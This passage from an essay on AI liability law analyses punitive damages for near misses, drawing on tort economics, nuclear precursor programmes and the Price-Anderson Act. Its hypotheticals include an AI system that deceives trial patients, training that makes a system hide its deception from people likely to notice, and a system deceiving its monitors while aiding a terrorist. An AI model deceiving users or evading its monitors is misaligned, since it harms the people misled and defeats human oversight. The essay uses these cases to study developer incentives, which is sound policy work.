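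That restriction is stricter than the incentives require. Suppose one system in 100 has a defect that is undetectable before deployment. A defective system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction and a 50% chance of first producing a near miss that reaches court. A system without the defect carries neither risk. At deployment, the chance of extinction is therefore one in a million, which makes *N* $80 billion, and the chance of a near-miss trial is 0.5%. The award should be $80 billion divided by 0.5%, or $16 trillion.

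Now suppose the court takes into account that the near miss revealed a defect in the system. Then *N* is $8 trillion and *q* is 50%, so the award is again $16 trillion. A court can therefore learn from the failure without distorting the developer's incentives if it revises both numbers. If it raised *N* to $8 trillion but left *q* at 0.5%, the award would be $1,600 trillion, a hundred times too high. Jurors could easily make this mistake, because a discovery about the system's dangers would draw their attention to *N* much more than to *q*.

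In the example, the court discovered a defect that the developer could not have found, and the correct award stayed the same. Waiting for a failure improves incentives only when the trial uncovers something the developer knew or could have changed, such as a safety test it skipped or a staff warning it ignored. Trials can be good at this because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. But an agency could also demand test results before deployment and fine developers that withheld them. The agency's main disadvantage is having to decide before seeing how the system behaves in use.

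#### Using a fee and an award together

Shavell finds that the best policy in his model combines liability with a tax. Injurers pay in full for harm that victims sue over, and the tax makes up for harm that never leads to a lawsuit. He gives liability the larger role because it needs no estimate of the risk, but a near-miss award does need one. The combination could still be useful if trials revealed differences between developers that an agency would miss.

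Suppose the agency charged both developers a fee before deployment, and after a near miss the court charged the careless one the rest of its *N*, divided by *q*. With a fee of $44 billion, the remainder would be $36 billion and the award $360 billion. The careless developer could pay that, since it started with $500 billion, but the careful developer would have overpaid by $36 billion.

Lowering the fee to $8 billion would be fair to the careful developer, but the careless one would then owe $720 billion after a near miss and have only $492 billion left to pay it. With *q* at 10%, the fee must be at least about $33 billion for the careless developer to be able to pay what it owes after a near miss. The careful developer then pays about $25 billion more than the harm it expects to cause.

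## What the awards would lead developers to prevent

A developer that expects to pay the right total for a catastrophic risk may still take the wrong precautions, because it chooses them by how much each would reduce that total. Suppose a developer has $500 billion, and its system has a 20% chance (*q*) of producing a near miss that does $100 million of harm and reaches court. If the uncollectable expected harm, *N*, is $80 billion, the right award is *N/q*, or $400 billion, which this developer can pay.

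The developer is considering three precautions. Retraining the system to be more honest would halve the chances of both a near miss and a catastrophe. A filter on the system's messages to patients would halve the chance of a near miss but leave a catastrophe just as likely. Cutting the system off from laboratories that could make a pathogen would halve the chance of a catastrophe but not protect the patients.

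| Precaution | Saving to society | Developer's saving, fixed award of $400 billion | Developer's saving, award follows *N* and *q*, unlimited assets | Developer's saving, award follows *N* and *q*, assets of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Message filter | $10 million | $40 billion | $10 million | $30 billion |
| No access to laboratories | $40 billion | $0 | $40 billion | $40 billion |

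If a court relied on industry averages, it would in effect make a fixed award. The developer would then spend up to $40 billion on a filter that prevents $10 million of expected harm, and nothing on keeping the system away from laboratories.

An award based on the developer's own *N* and *q* corrects both mistakes, provided the developer can pay. The filter makes near misses half as common, but the award doubles to $800 billion, so the developer saves only on the patients' ordinary damages. A developer with only $500 billion cannot pay the doubled award. With the filter, it expects to lose 10% of $500 billion, or $50 billion, which is $30 billion less than without the filter. Even if the court estimates every number correctly, a developer that cannot pay the full award gains by removing only near misses.

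The developer could even gain by making a catastrophe more likely. Suppose it trains the system until it deceives only people who are unlikely to notice. The share of near misses that reach court falls from 20% to 2%, but the system gets better at hiding what it does, which raises *N* to $100 billion. The right award would be $5 trillion. The developer could pay only a tenth of that, so its expected payment falls from $80 billion to $10 billion.

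### Fewer warnings, same danger

Weil also worries that developers would prevent near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk, so he wants elasticity to weigh heavily in his formula. In the AXRP interview he calls this a form of Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake.

The elasticity term can direct a developer's effort even when the awards are fixed. Suppose a system is equally likely to injure patients by deceiving them or by misreading their records, and does the same harm either way. The elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for misread records. Of the $80 billion the developer expects to pay, about $67 billion is for deception and $13 billion is for misread records. Halving deception saves the developer $33 billion and gains society $40 billion. Halving misread records saves the developer $7 billion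 and gains society $8 billion. Both savings are a little smaller than society's gains, but they are in the right proportion to each other.

The term is less useful when there are two ways to prevent the same injury. Both retraining and the filter reduce deception, but only retraining reduces the catastrophic risk. In a comment on his proposal, Weil suggests that a court might choose between them by considering the most cost-effective measures the developer could have taken to reduce the injury further. It would award punitive damages only to the extent that those measures would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. This goes beyond his formula, in which only relative elasticity counts.

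Suppose the filter costs $5 million and retraining costs $10 billion. For a developer that has done neither, the filter is the cheaper way to prevent deception, so the court awards no punitive damages. The developer then has no reason to retrain, although retraining would save society $40 billion. The test, read literally, even gives the developer a reason to leave the filter off, because once the filter is in place, retraining may be the best measure left, which would make the developer liable for the full award. A court could avoid this by asking whether any worthwhile precaution would have reduced both risks, but it would then be judging how the developer should have built its system, which Weil hoped to leave to developers.

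Weil concedes that his scheme is weak where near misses are unlikely, but its effect depends on whether developers expect near misses, and none has to occur. If developers think one is likely, they may be careful enough to prevent them all, in which case nobody pays damages. But the people in charge have to believe that a dangerous system would probably fail in some smaller way first. Where they do not believe this, Weil would want other policies, though he says in another comment that it is unclear whether any that would help much are politically feasible.

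His partial reply is that even if one system would never produce a near miss, a slightly different one might, and a developer may not know which it is building. Suppose one in five possible versions of a system is clumsy enough to be caught deceiving people, and the other four would never be caught. The developer still faces a 20% chance of an award. That risk protects the public only if the precautions that improve the clumsy version also make the other four safer.

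Trout doubts that courts will find many harms correlated with uninsurable risks and calls the signal to developers "very oblique and noisy". A developer deciding whether to cut its system off from laboratories would have to predict whether a jury in a case about deceived patients would give it credit for doing so. If the fee Trout proposes depended only on computing power, it would not reward that precaution either.

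### When higher damages for small accidents backfire

Economists had already studied whether a court should set damages above the harm for small accidents when a firm cannot pay for large ones. Boyd and Ingberman (1994), in *Noncompensatory Damages and Potential Insolvency*, found that higher damages can help where care makes accidents less likely, but do harm where care makes them less severe. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003) extend their analysis in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*.

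Air crashes are an example of the first kind, because careful flying makes them less frequent but no less deadly. Suppose a firm has $50 million. Half of its accidents do $10 million of harm and half do $80 million, and it can affect only how often they happen. The average harm is $45 million, but the firm pays $10 million for a small accident and all $50 million it has for a large one, an average of $30 million. If the court charges $40 million for each small accident, the average payment rises to $45 million and the firm takes the right amount of care.

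If the firm had only $40 million, no award could raise its average payment to $45 million. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that higher damages solve the problem completely only if the firm's assets at least equal the average harm. The same limit applies to near-miss awards. In the example at the start of this section, the small chance of extinction raises the average harm per incident from $100 million to about $400 billion, so the developer would need at least that much in assets for the awards to solve the problem completely.

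The court could get the same result by charging $45 million for every accident, large or small. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prefer this flat charge because the court needs to know only the average harm. To set punitive damages, it also needs to know the harm in the case, the range of possible harms and the firm's assets. Assets matter because a firm with $80 million would already pay in full for every accident, so only poorer firms should pay punitive damages. A court would therefore have to charge a poorer firm more than a rich one for the same small accident.

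#### Sprinklers and shutdown systems

The second kind of precaution makes accidents smaller. Suppose a warehouse has a 10% chance of a fire, which would do $100 million of harm to its neighbours without sprinklers and $20 million with them. Sprinklers cost $2 million, and the owner has $50 million. Without sprinklers, the owner expects to pay $5 million in damages, because it can pay no more than the $50 million it has. With them, it spends $2 million and expects to pay another $2 million in damages, so it installs them.

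Now suppose the court doubles the damages. With sprinklers, a fire costs the owner $40 million, and the owner's expected total cost is $6 million. Without sprinklers, the expected total is still $5 million, because the original damages would already take everything the owner has. The owner therefore leaves the sprinklers out, and the expected cost to society rises from $4 million to $10 million.

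Boyd and Ingberman propose lower damages for cases like this, while Dari Mattiacci and de Geest recommend a negligence rule with ordinary compensation. A negligence rule requires the court to know which precautions are reasonable, which is easier for warehouses than for AI.

Some AI precautions work like sprinklers, limiting the harm after a failure starts. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of misbehaving. It does $100 million of harm if the developer can shut it down quickly and $1 trillion if not. Under ordinary damages, a developer with $500 billion in assets expects to pay $100 billion without a shutdown system and only $20 million with one. But if a court adds a fixed award of $400 billion when the developer contains the failure, the expected payment with a shutdown system rises to about $80 billion. The developer would then spend no more than $20 billion on a precaution that reduces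 expected harm to society by almost $200 billion.

Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, make this objection to punitive damages in general. A firm that has done enormous harm is bankrupt whatever the court orders, so extra damages fall on firms that have done little harm, which is the outcome society should encourage. A court could avoid the problem by lowering *N* for a developer whose shutdown system worked. Jurors might find that difficult, because the evidence that the shutdown system mattered would also be evidence of how dangerous the AI was.

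Many activities allow some precautions that make accidents less likely and others that make them less harmful. A shipowner, for example, can buy navigation equipment and lifeboats. An owner who expects any wreck to bankrupt the company has no financial reason to buy lifeboats, but may spend too much on navigation. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, find that such overspending occurs only with precautions that make accidents less likely. A developer that expected any near miss to ruin it might likewise spend heavily on preventing incidents and little on containing them.

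#### Keeping assets out of reach

Firms can also respond to higher damages by arranging to have less to lose, as Craswell warned. Che and Spier give the example of a taxi owner with a $300 licence and $200 in cash from the business. The owner can cut the chance of a $1,000 accident from 20% to 10% with $18 worth of effort. If a lender has first claim on the licence, the owner still stands to lose the $200. The effort then saves the owner $20 on average, so the owner makes it. But if the owner also borrows against the $200 and spends the loan, an accident costs the owner nothing, and the owner has no financial reason to make the effort.

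Higher damages make this kind of borrowing more attractive. A developer facing a possible $400 billion award might borrow against its data centres and pay the money out to shareholders. Capital kept in the company also becomes more expensive. Boyd and Ingberman (1996), in *The "Polluter Pays Principle"*, show that a firm counts the chance of bankruptcy as part of the cost of each dollar it invests, because victims would take that dollar in a bankruptcy. If near-miss awards gave a developer a 20% chance of bankruptcy, every dollar it kept would cost it an extra 20 cents on average. Boyd and Ingberman (1999), in *Do Punitive Damages Promote Deterrence?*, examine punitive damages when a firm's assets can change in this way.

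Punitive damages may have had little effect on safety. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi compared American states with and without them, using measures such as accident rates, chemical spills and medical malpractice injuries, and found no significant deterrent effect. This weakens the case for using them against AI developers, but the comparison may understate deterrence because many companies operate in several states and face punitive damages in some of them wherever they are based. It also provides little evidence about awards large enough to threaten a company's survival.

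### Punishing attempts

Criminal law offers a more favourable precedent. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that punishing failed attempts as well as successful ones increases deterrence, which is especially useful when the penalty for the completed crime is already at its maximum. Suppose someone offers an arsonist $30,000 in advance to burn down a building. The fire has a 50% chance of taking hold, the police are certain to catch him, and the largest fine he can pay is $40,000. If the law punishes only successful arson, his expected fine is $20,000, so he accepts the job. If it also punishes failed attempts, he is certain to be fined $40,000, so he refuses.

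Extinction is the extreme case, since no penalty could follow it. In Shavell's account, a court with full information would base the penalty for an attempt on the harm the attempt could have done. A court with less information would also have to estimate the chance that the attempt would have succeeded. A court setting a near-miss award would have to make much the same estimate.

But the arsonist's failed and successful fires begin with the same decision, so he cannot avoid the penalty for failure without giving up arson or escaping detection. A developer chooses neither a near miss nor a catastrophe, and it may be able to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Attempts can also be punished when no one is hurt. The closer equivalent for AI would be a penalty for deploying a dangerous system, whether or not it had hurt anyone.

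### Whether small failures predict large ones

Preventing near misses reduces the risk of catastrophe only if the two share causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried for decades to measure this connection at nuclear power plants. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a review panel recommended in 1978 that analysts study minor events that might have led to serious accidents. The NRC set up a programme to do this after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

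Plant operators must report certain failures, and the NRC's analysts use a computer model of the plant to estimate how close the more serious ones came to damaging the reactor core. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, they calculate the chance that it would lead to core damage, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page. If safety equipment was merely out of order, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, although the threshold for some disruptions is higher.

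The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. One was a failed part that disabled an emergency diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant for 96 days. The failure hurt nobody, but the plant might have needed the generator to run safety equipment during a power cut. Maintaining such generators therefore prevents small failures and makes core damage less likely, as the retraining did in the AI example.

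Most precursors, however, contribute little to the total risk. The NRC identified 74 between 2015 and 2024, and two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. If operators had prevented the other 72, the number of precursors would have fallen by 97% but the estimated risk by only about 35%. A company that tried to reduce the number of incidents could report great progress while most of the risk remained.

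These figures don't show that small failures predict large ones, because assumptions about how one failure leads to another are already built into the NRC's models. No American power reactor suffered core damage in those ten years, so there was no accident to check the estimates against. But the models have a firmer basis than a general resemblance between small accidents and large ones, because engineers know which pumps, valves and generators would have to fail before the core was damaged, and they have records of how often such parts break.

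With estimates like these, a court could calculate an award fairly easily. When one of the South Texas reactors lost outside power in July 2024, the NRC put the chance of core damage at four in a million. If core damage always caused $100 billion of uncollectable harm, the award would be $400,000. The AI example assumes a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and a one-in-five chance of a near miss, which implies five extinctions per million near misses, close to the South Texas probability. The award is $400 billion, a million times larger, because extinction would be 800,000 times as costly. A court could therefore order a developer to pay that amount without a comparable model of how a deceptive recruiting system might go on to kill everyone.

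The NRC also depends on operators to report their failures. It uses the results to inform Congress, improve its models and share lessons with the industry, and an analyst's probability calculation does not make an operator liable for damages. A developer that reported a near miss, however, could be giving its victims the evidence for a $400 billion claim, so it would have good reason not to look for near misses at all.

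## Which part of the risk the award should cover

How much a developer has to fear from reporting a near miss depends on which risks a court counts in *N*, the uncollectable expected harm. The examples so far have mostly used $80 billion, the expected harm from a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive. A real system would create many risks. Some could cause slightly more harm than the developer could pay for, some would be unrelated to the failure being litigated, and some would fall partly on the developer itself.

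The ordinary formula, *H/p*, makes an injurer expect to pay once for the harm it does to other people. By that standard, the award should cover any of these portions of the risk that the developer would not otherwise pay for.

### The whole loss or only the excess

Suppose a developer has $100 billion that a court could collect (*W*), and its system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that does $150 billion of harm but leaves the courts working. The expected harm is $1.5 billion. Under ordinary damages, the developer already faces a 1% chance of losing its full $100 billion, an expected payment of $1 billion, so only $500 million of the expected harm is left uncharged.

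A near-miss award could count the whole $150 billion loss or only the $50 billion that the developer could not pay. Counting the excess brings the developer's expected payments to $1.5 billion, the same as the expected harm. Counting the whole loss brings them to $2.5 billion. So if each catastrophe has probability *r* and does harm *L*, and the developer would pay *A* towards it, the right figure is

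*N = sum of r × (L − A)*

Here *A* equals *W* if a court survives to collect it and zero if none does, so there is nothing to subtract for extinction. For a $10 trillion disaster that leaves the courts working, subtracting $100 billion changes the figure by 1%. The choice therefore matters mainly for disasters that cost up to a few times what the developer has. If Weil is right that most of the expected harm from AI lies in truly catastrophic scenarios, the choice will seldom change an award by much.

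Weil seems to count the whole loss. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives a version of the drug trial in which the system had a 0.2% chance of causing an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. He puts the expected harm at $2 billion, so each of 100 injured patients receives $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation. If the developer had $100 billion, the expected harm beyond what it could pay would be $1.8 billion. Weil also describes *N* as the area under a risk curve beyond the insurable limit, which fits either method. If the curve shows the chance that harm will exceed each amount, the area is the expected excess. If it shows each amount of harm multiplied by its probability, the area is the whole loss.

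Counting the whole loss also makes the developer's expected payments drop sharply once a disaster is small enough for it to pay in full. A precaution that reduced the $150 billion disaster to $90 billion, which the developer could pay in full, would save society $600 million in expected harm. If the award counts only the excess, the developer would also save $600 million. If the award counts the whole loss, the developer's expected payments would fall from $2.5 billion to $900 million, so it would spend up to $1.6 billion on a precaution worth $600 million to society.

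The argument for an award that covers the whole loss is that courts may overestimate *A*, the amount they could collect. Suppose a court estimates *A* at $100 billion for a $150 billion disaster, which leaves an excess of $50 billion. If victims would really get only $30 billion, the right figure is $120 billion, and the whole loss is closer to that than the $50 billion excess is. This is a reason for courts to estimate *A* cautiously, but they could still subtract it.

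### Who should prove where the line lies

In the AXRP interview, Weil suggests starting from a low limit, such as $10 billion, which is roughly where he thinks current insurance policies stop. If a developer showed it could insure against $100 billion of harm, the limit would rise to $100 billion, and the court would leave smaller risks to ordinary damages.

Drawing the line above or below what the developer could pay distorts its incentives. Suppose a developer that could pay $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. Its expected ordinary damages are $500 million, which already equals the expected harm. If the court drew the line at $10 billion and counted the whole $50 billion loss, it would charge the developer another $500 million for the same risk. Now suppose the developer could pay only $10 billion but the court drew the line at $100 billion. The award would add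 nothing, and the developer would expect to pay only $100 million for $500 million of expected harm.

Putting the burden on the developer makes sense because it knows its own finances and can ask insurers for quotes. The burden also gives the developer a reason to look for more cover. But a developer could show the court a quote for a $100 billion policy it never bought, and victims of a disaster would collect nothing from that quote. The court should therefore move the line only for money and policies the developer had when it deployed the system, and only for the kinds of harm the policies covered.

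The line is harder to draw if victims can also sue other defendants, such as the drug company that used the system. They might then collect more, though Weil says in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that joint liability would raise the largest payable claim less than tenfold. If the developer had $100 billion and the drug company had $50 billion, victims could collect up to $150 billion, but the developer would still lose only its own $100 billion. The developer's incentives would improve only if the drug company passed some of its risk back, for instance by paying less for an unsafe system.

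The awards could also shift the limit above which damages are uncollectable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI, lists limiting or barring punitive damages among the ways to make liability more insurable, and notes that Weil wants to expand them. If insurers responded to near-miss awards by offering less cover, more disasters would become uncollectable and *N* would rise. The blueprint also suggests raising the limit through an insurer that developers own together and through catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the risk to investors.

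### Nuclear power's uncharged layer

American nuclear plants have operated under a limit of this kind since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how it works. Each site carries $500 million of liability insurance, the most the market offers. If an accident does more harm than that, the operator of every large reactor pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and the payments for 95 reactors total $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

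No American accident has come near the limit. The largest payout, after Three Mile Island, was about $71 million. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan reportedly caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, the limit would be $47.8 billion, leaving more than $42 billion of that damage uncharged.

The uncharged layer starts much lower for the operator at fault. Its insurer pays the first $500 million, and the operator then owes at most $166 million per reactor, the same as operators that had no accident. Legal Planet's *The Story of the Price-Anderson Act* (2011) argues that liability therefore gives no operator a reason to be safer than the others, or to avoid building near New York or Los Angeles, where an accident would do the most harm. An operator would also lose its plant, but that loss would be about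 the same in a remote area.

Removing the cap would make operators pay for only part of this layer, since an operator whose liability exceeded its assets could choose bankruptcy, as Legal Planet also notes. Some operators may have few assets. *Nuclear Power: Still Not Viable without Subsidies*, Earth Track's report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites a government finding that separate limited liability companies owned nearly 30% of reactors in 2004.

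The report also questions whether the insurance limit reflects what insurers could provide. A proposed reactor at Calvert Cliffs, in Maryland, would have carried about $6.5 billion of cover for damage to the owner's property and interruption of its business. That is 14 times the roughly $450 million of cover the law required for harm to others, or about seven times if we exclude the $3.2 billion of property cover that applied only to certain terrorist attacks. Property losses are easier to insure than harm to others, because they can't exceed the plant's value. Still, the figures suggest that the limit depends partly on how much cover operators want to buy.

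Under Price-Anderson, operators gain from a low limit because the law excuses them from liability above it. Weil's rule would reverse this incentive, because a developer that claimed it could insure little would face a larger award.

#### What the uncharged layer is worth

Economists have tried to value the protection the cap gives each reactor. This value equals the excess in *N*, the expected harm the operator does not pay for.

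Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy in 1990 by extrapolating from the premiums that operators paid for the insurance they did carry. Their highest figure was $33 million per reactor per year. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Anthony Heyes later rejected both sets of figures, including his own, in the magazine *Regulation* (2002). He wrote that the method assumes somebody at the insurance company knows the true odds of a disaster, and that nobody there does.

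In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) instead used government studies of reactor accidents, and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. It defined the subsidy as the difference between a premium for full cover and one for $10 billion, so the subsidy should cover only losses above $10 billion, but its calculation counted the whole loss from a $500 billion accident. Subtracting the $10 billion lowers the figure by only 2%. A larger problem is that the estimate is 40 times what the CBO's own odds imply. It expected three such accidents in 100 million years, and multiplying those odds by $500 billion gives $15,000 a year.

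| Estimate | Value per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell's highest figure | $33 million |
| The same figure after Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | $3.3 million to $8.3 million |
| CBO's stated figure | $600,000 |
| CBO's odds multiplied by its damage | $15,000 |

The highest figure is 2,200 times the lowest. Earth Track gives an even higher upper figure, 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or nearly $200 million a year for a large reactor. It apparently took the figure from Heyes, although the dollar estimates he discusses come to less than half a cent. Choosing between the whole loss and the excess matters far less than any of these disagreements, and engineers have much better models of reactors than anyone has of AI.

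The size of the cap's effect on safety is also uncertain. In a Canadian lawsuit over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that accidents must be more likely when operators are liable for only a few cents of each dollar of harm, but that he could not say how much more likely.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI. Weil disagrees. He argues that regulators can make up for weak liability in nuclear power because they know how to make a plant safe, but that nobody knows how to write rules that would make very capable AI systems safe. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

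### One kind of failure or every kind

The drug-trial system deceived patients. Suppose $50 billion of its $80 billion in uncollectable expected harm came from scenarios in which it deceives people, and the other $30 billion from scenarios in which terrorists use it to make a pathogen. In the patients' lawsuit, the court could base punitive damages on the $50 billion alone or on the full $80 billion.

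The reasoning behind *H/p* favours the narrower charge. A firm caught dumping waste pays for its other hidden dumps because they resemble the one in court, but not for the faulty brakes on its lorries. The narrower charge also fits the evidence, since a trial about deceived patients would reveal a lot about how the system deceives people but little about whether it would help a terrorist.

But some kinds of failure may never produce a near miss. If a pathogen scenario would give no warning, and the chance of a lawsuit over deception is 10%, an award for deception alone would be $500 billion. The developer would expect to pay $50 billion, and nothing for the other $30 billion of risk. Charging for the whole risk would raise the award to $800 billion and the expected payment to the full $80 billion, if the developer could pay the award.

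Under the broader charge, however, a developer that eliminated deception completely would never face the lawsuit. It would save $80 billion although it had removed only $50 billion of expected harm, and it would again pay nothing for the pathogen risk.

#### How courts could charge twice

Suppose misuse can also cause a near miss. For example, a terrorist might make a pathogen that sickens a few people. Each kind of lawsuit has an independent 10% chance of happening.

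| What each court charges for | Divisor | Award for deception | Award for misuse | Total expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kind of failure in its own case | 10% | $500 billion | $300 billion | $80 billion |
| All the risk, ignoring the other possible lawsuit | 10% | $800 billion | $800 billion | $160 billion |
| All the risk, allowing for both possible lawsuits | 20% | $400 billion | $400 billion | $80 billion |

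In the second row, the developer pays for everything twice. Weil's formula is meant to give the result in the third row, but two juries in different states, each unaware of the other's case, could easily produce the result in the second.

A legislature could instead order the first court to charge for the whole risk and bar later courts from charging for it again. The chance of at least one lawsuit is 19%, so the first award would be $421 billion.

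Even with the narrower charge, courts can count a risk twice if one catastrophe involves both failures. Suppose $20 billion of the $80 billion comes from scenarios in which the system deceives its monitors while helping a terrorist. If both courts counted those scenarios in full, the developer would expect to pay $100 billion. To avoid this, the courts would have to agree on how to divide the overlap.

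New versions of a system raise a similar problem. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* treats the risks of a modified version separately, which is consistent with charging once as long as each award covers one decision to deploy. If retraining halved the original $80 billion of expected harm, the new version would add $40 billion, and a court should charge that sum even if the first version had already led to an award. The court should not charge for the original $80 billion again.

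Weil's position is unclear because his formula spreads all of the uncollectable risk across the lawsuits, while his comment on precautions would limit the award to risks that precautions against the harm in the lawsuit would also reduce. The narrower version is easier to prove and less likely to charge a defendant twice for the same risk. However, it needs a separate measure, such as a fee or regulation, to cover dangers that give no warning.

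### Losses the developer already fears

A catastrophe would hurt the developer too, so it has some reason to avoid one even without the threat of a lawsuit. For extinction, subtracting the developer's own share of the harm makes almost no difference to the award. Weil considers a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million a life, the expected harm to the world is $80 billion, and the developer's expected gain is $50 billion. An executive's own risk of dying accounts for only $10 of that harm. If the company had a million shareholders, their combined risk would account for $10 million.

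The developer's financial ruin is harder to account for. Suppose the $150 billion disaster would also wipe out $400 billion of the developer's future profits, which victims could never collect. The developer would then lose $500 billion in total from a disaster that did $150 billion of harm to others, so an extra charge seems unnecessary.

That depends on where the profits go. If the disaster destroys something valuable that nobody else can supply, the $400 billion in lost profits is a further loss to society. The total loss is then $550 billion, of which the developer bears $500 billion, so it should still pay for the remaining $50 billion. But if customers move to equally good rivals, the rivals gain the profits the developer loses. Society loses only $150 billion, and the developer's own $500 billion loss already gives it more than enough reason to be careful, so the court should charge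 nothing extra for that disaster.

The same distinction applies to nuclear plants. Heyes expects an operator to suffer enormous losses from damage to its own site and reputation, though far less than the $100 billion that a worst-case accident could cost. The operator already bears the loss of the wrecked plant, but that loss should not reduce the charge for harm to other people. A fine should reduce that charge, because the operator pays the fine for the same harm.

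### Risks that users accept

Customers sometimes accept a risk in exchange for a lower price. If a million people know that a product has a one-in-10,000 chance of costing them $10,000, each will pay about $1 less for it. The seller loses $1 million in revenue, equal to the expected harm, so an award for the same harm would make the seller pay twice. Trout similarly expects insurance to improve safety less when accidents harm a product's own buyers, because the market already puts some pressure on the seller.

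This reasoning mostly fails for catastrophes. A customer who refuses to buy an AI system is still in danger if other people buy it, so the danger does not lower the price the customer will pay. With a billion users and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, users' own lives account for $10 billion of the $80 billion. Subtracting that sum would leave their deaths out of the award, even though the price never reflected them. The patients in the drug trial have an even stronger claim, since the system deceived them about what they were accepting.

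### Benefits to other people

An AI system may also help people who never pay for it, for example by making a pandemic less likely. Suppose a system would cause $80 billion of expected harm, give outsiders $30 billion of benefits, and earn its developer $60 billion. Society would gain $10 billion on balance if the developer deployed it. But a developer that expects to pay for all the harm and receives nothing for the benefits to outsiders will not deploy it.

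Either subtracting the benefits from the award or paying an equal subsidy would solve this. Weil prefers grants, tax credits and prizes, because they can go to the kinds of AI that produce the benefits. Heyes likewise writes that if the government wants to help the nuclear industry, it should send money and leave the incentives for safe operation intact.

The difference is clearer when the benefits are larger. If the system gave outsiders $100 billion of benefits, subtracting them from $80 billion of harm would leave nothing to charge. The developer would then have no reason to spend $1 billion on halving the risk, although doing so would save society $40 billion. If the developer instead received a $100 billion subsidy and paid for all the harm, it would spend the $1 billion.

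A court would also struggle to check the benefits a developer claims. A developer might argue that its system prevented a more reckless rival from releasing a worse one. That could be true, but the rival could say the same about the developer, and if courts accepted both arguments, neither company would pay.

### People who do not exist yet

The $80 billion figure covers only the eight billion people now alive. In the AXRP interview, Weil says the law should make developers feel the loss of "eight billion people and all future civilization". Including future civilization would raise the figure considerably, by an amount that depends on how a court valued it.

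Suppose 100 million people would be born each year if humanity survived, and a court valued each life at $10 million. Each year's births would be worth $1 quadrillion. If the court discounted future lives by 2% a year, all later generations would be worth $50 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then cost $130 billion, instead of the $80 billion it would cost if the court counted only people alive today. At a discount rate of 0.1%, it would cost $1.08 trillion.

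*H* measures harm to people who exist and suffer it, so it leaves out people who are never born, since they have no injury to value. Economists who want developers to weigh every loss have a reason to include them, but philosophers disagree about whether preventing a person's existence is a loss at all. Regulators' $10 million doesn't help value these people, because it reflects what living people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves.

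Weil's theory of the award also leaves open whether it should cover future generations. He wants punitive damages to bring forward the compensation that victims would have received, and people who are never born would have received none. When AXRP's host suggested that an award could value lost years of life separately from what survivors could sue for, Weil agreed that courts might adopt a slightly different idea of punitive damages. That idea could cover future generations, but a court that adopted it would be choosing a theory of value that tort law does not contain.

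A disaster that humanity survives is different because it can harm people born afterward. If it poisoned farmland for 200 years, the losses of people born in the next century would belong in *N*, although the court would still have to choose a discount rate.

In practice, the choice may not affect the developer's incentives, because with $500 billion in assets and a 10% chance of a near-miss lawsuit, it could not pay the full charge even if the award covered only people now alive.

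| Portion of the risk | For counting it | Against counting it | Does the reasoning behind *H/p* settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss the developer would pay for after a disaster | Courts may collect less than they expect | Ordinary damages already charge for it | Yes, leave it out |
| Loss beyond what the developer would pay | Nothing else charges for it | Its size depends on uncertain assets | Yes, include it |
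| Harm close to the insurability line | The developer may be unable to pay | The developer may pay twice | No, it depends on evidence and the burden of proof |
| Risk from the kind of failure in court | It resembles the harm in court | It may overlap with another lawsuit | Yes, include it once |
| Risk from other kinds of failure | It may never produce its own near miss | Another court may charge for it | Only that the developer should pay for it once |
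| The developer's own losses | They are part of society's loss | The developer already bears them | Yes, leave them out |
| Catastrophic harm to users | Refusing to buy does not protect them | They chose to use the system | Yes, include it unless the price reflects it |
| Benefits to others, as a deduction | A full charge may block useful systems | A subsidy keeps the incentive for safety | No |
| Deaths of people now alive | They are harm to others | Tort law undervalues death | Yes, but it does not set the value of a life |
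| Harm to future people who will exist | They will suffer it | It is distant and hard to value | Yes, but it does not set the discount rate |
| People who would never be born | Society may lose by their absence | Nobody suffers an injury | No |

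## Whether the law can punish for harm that did not happen

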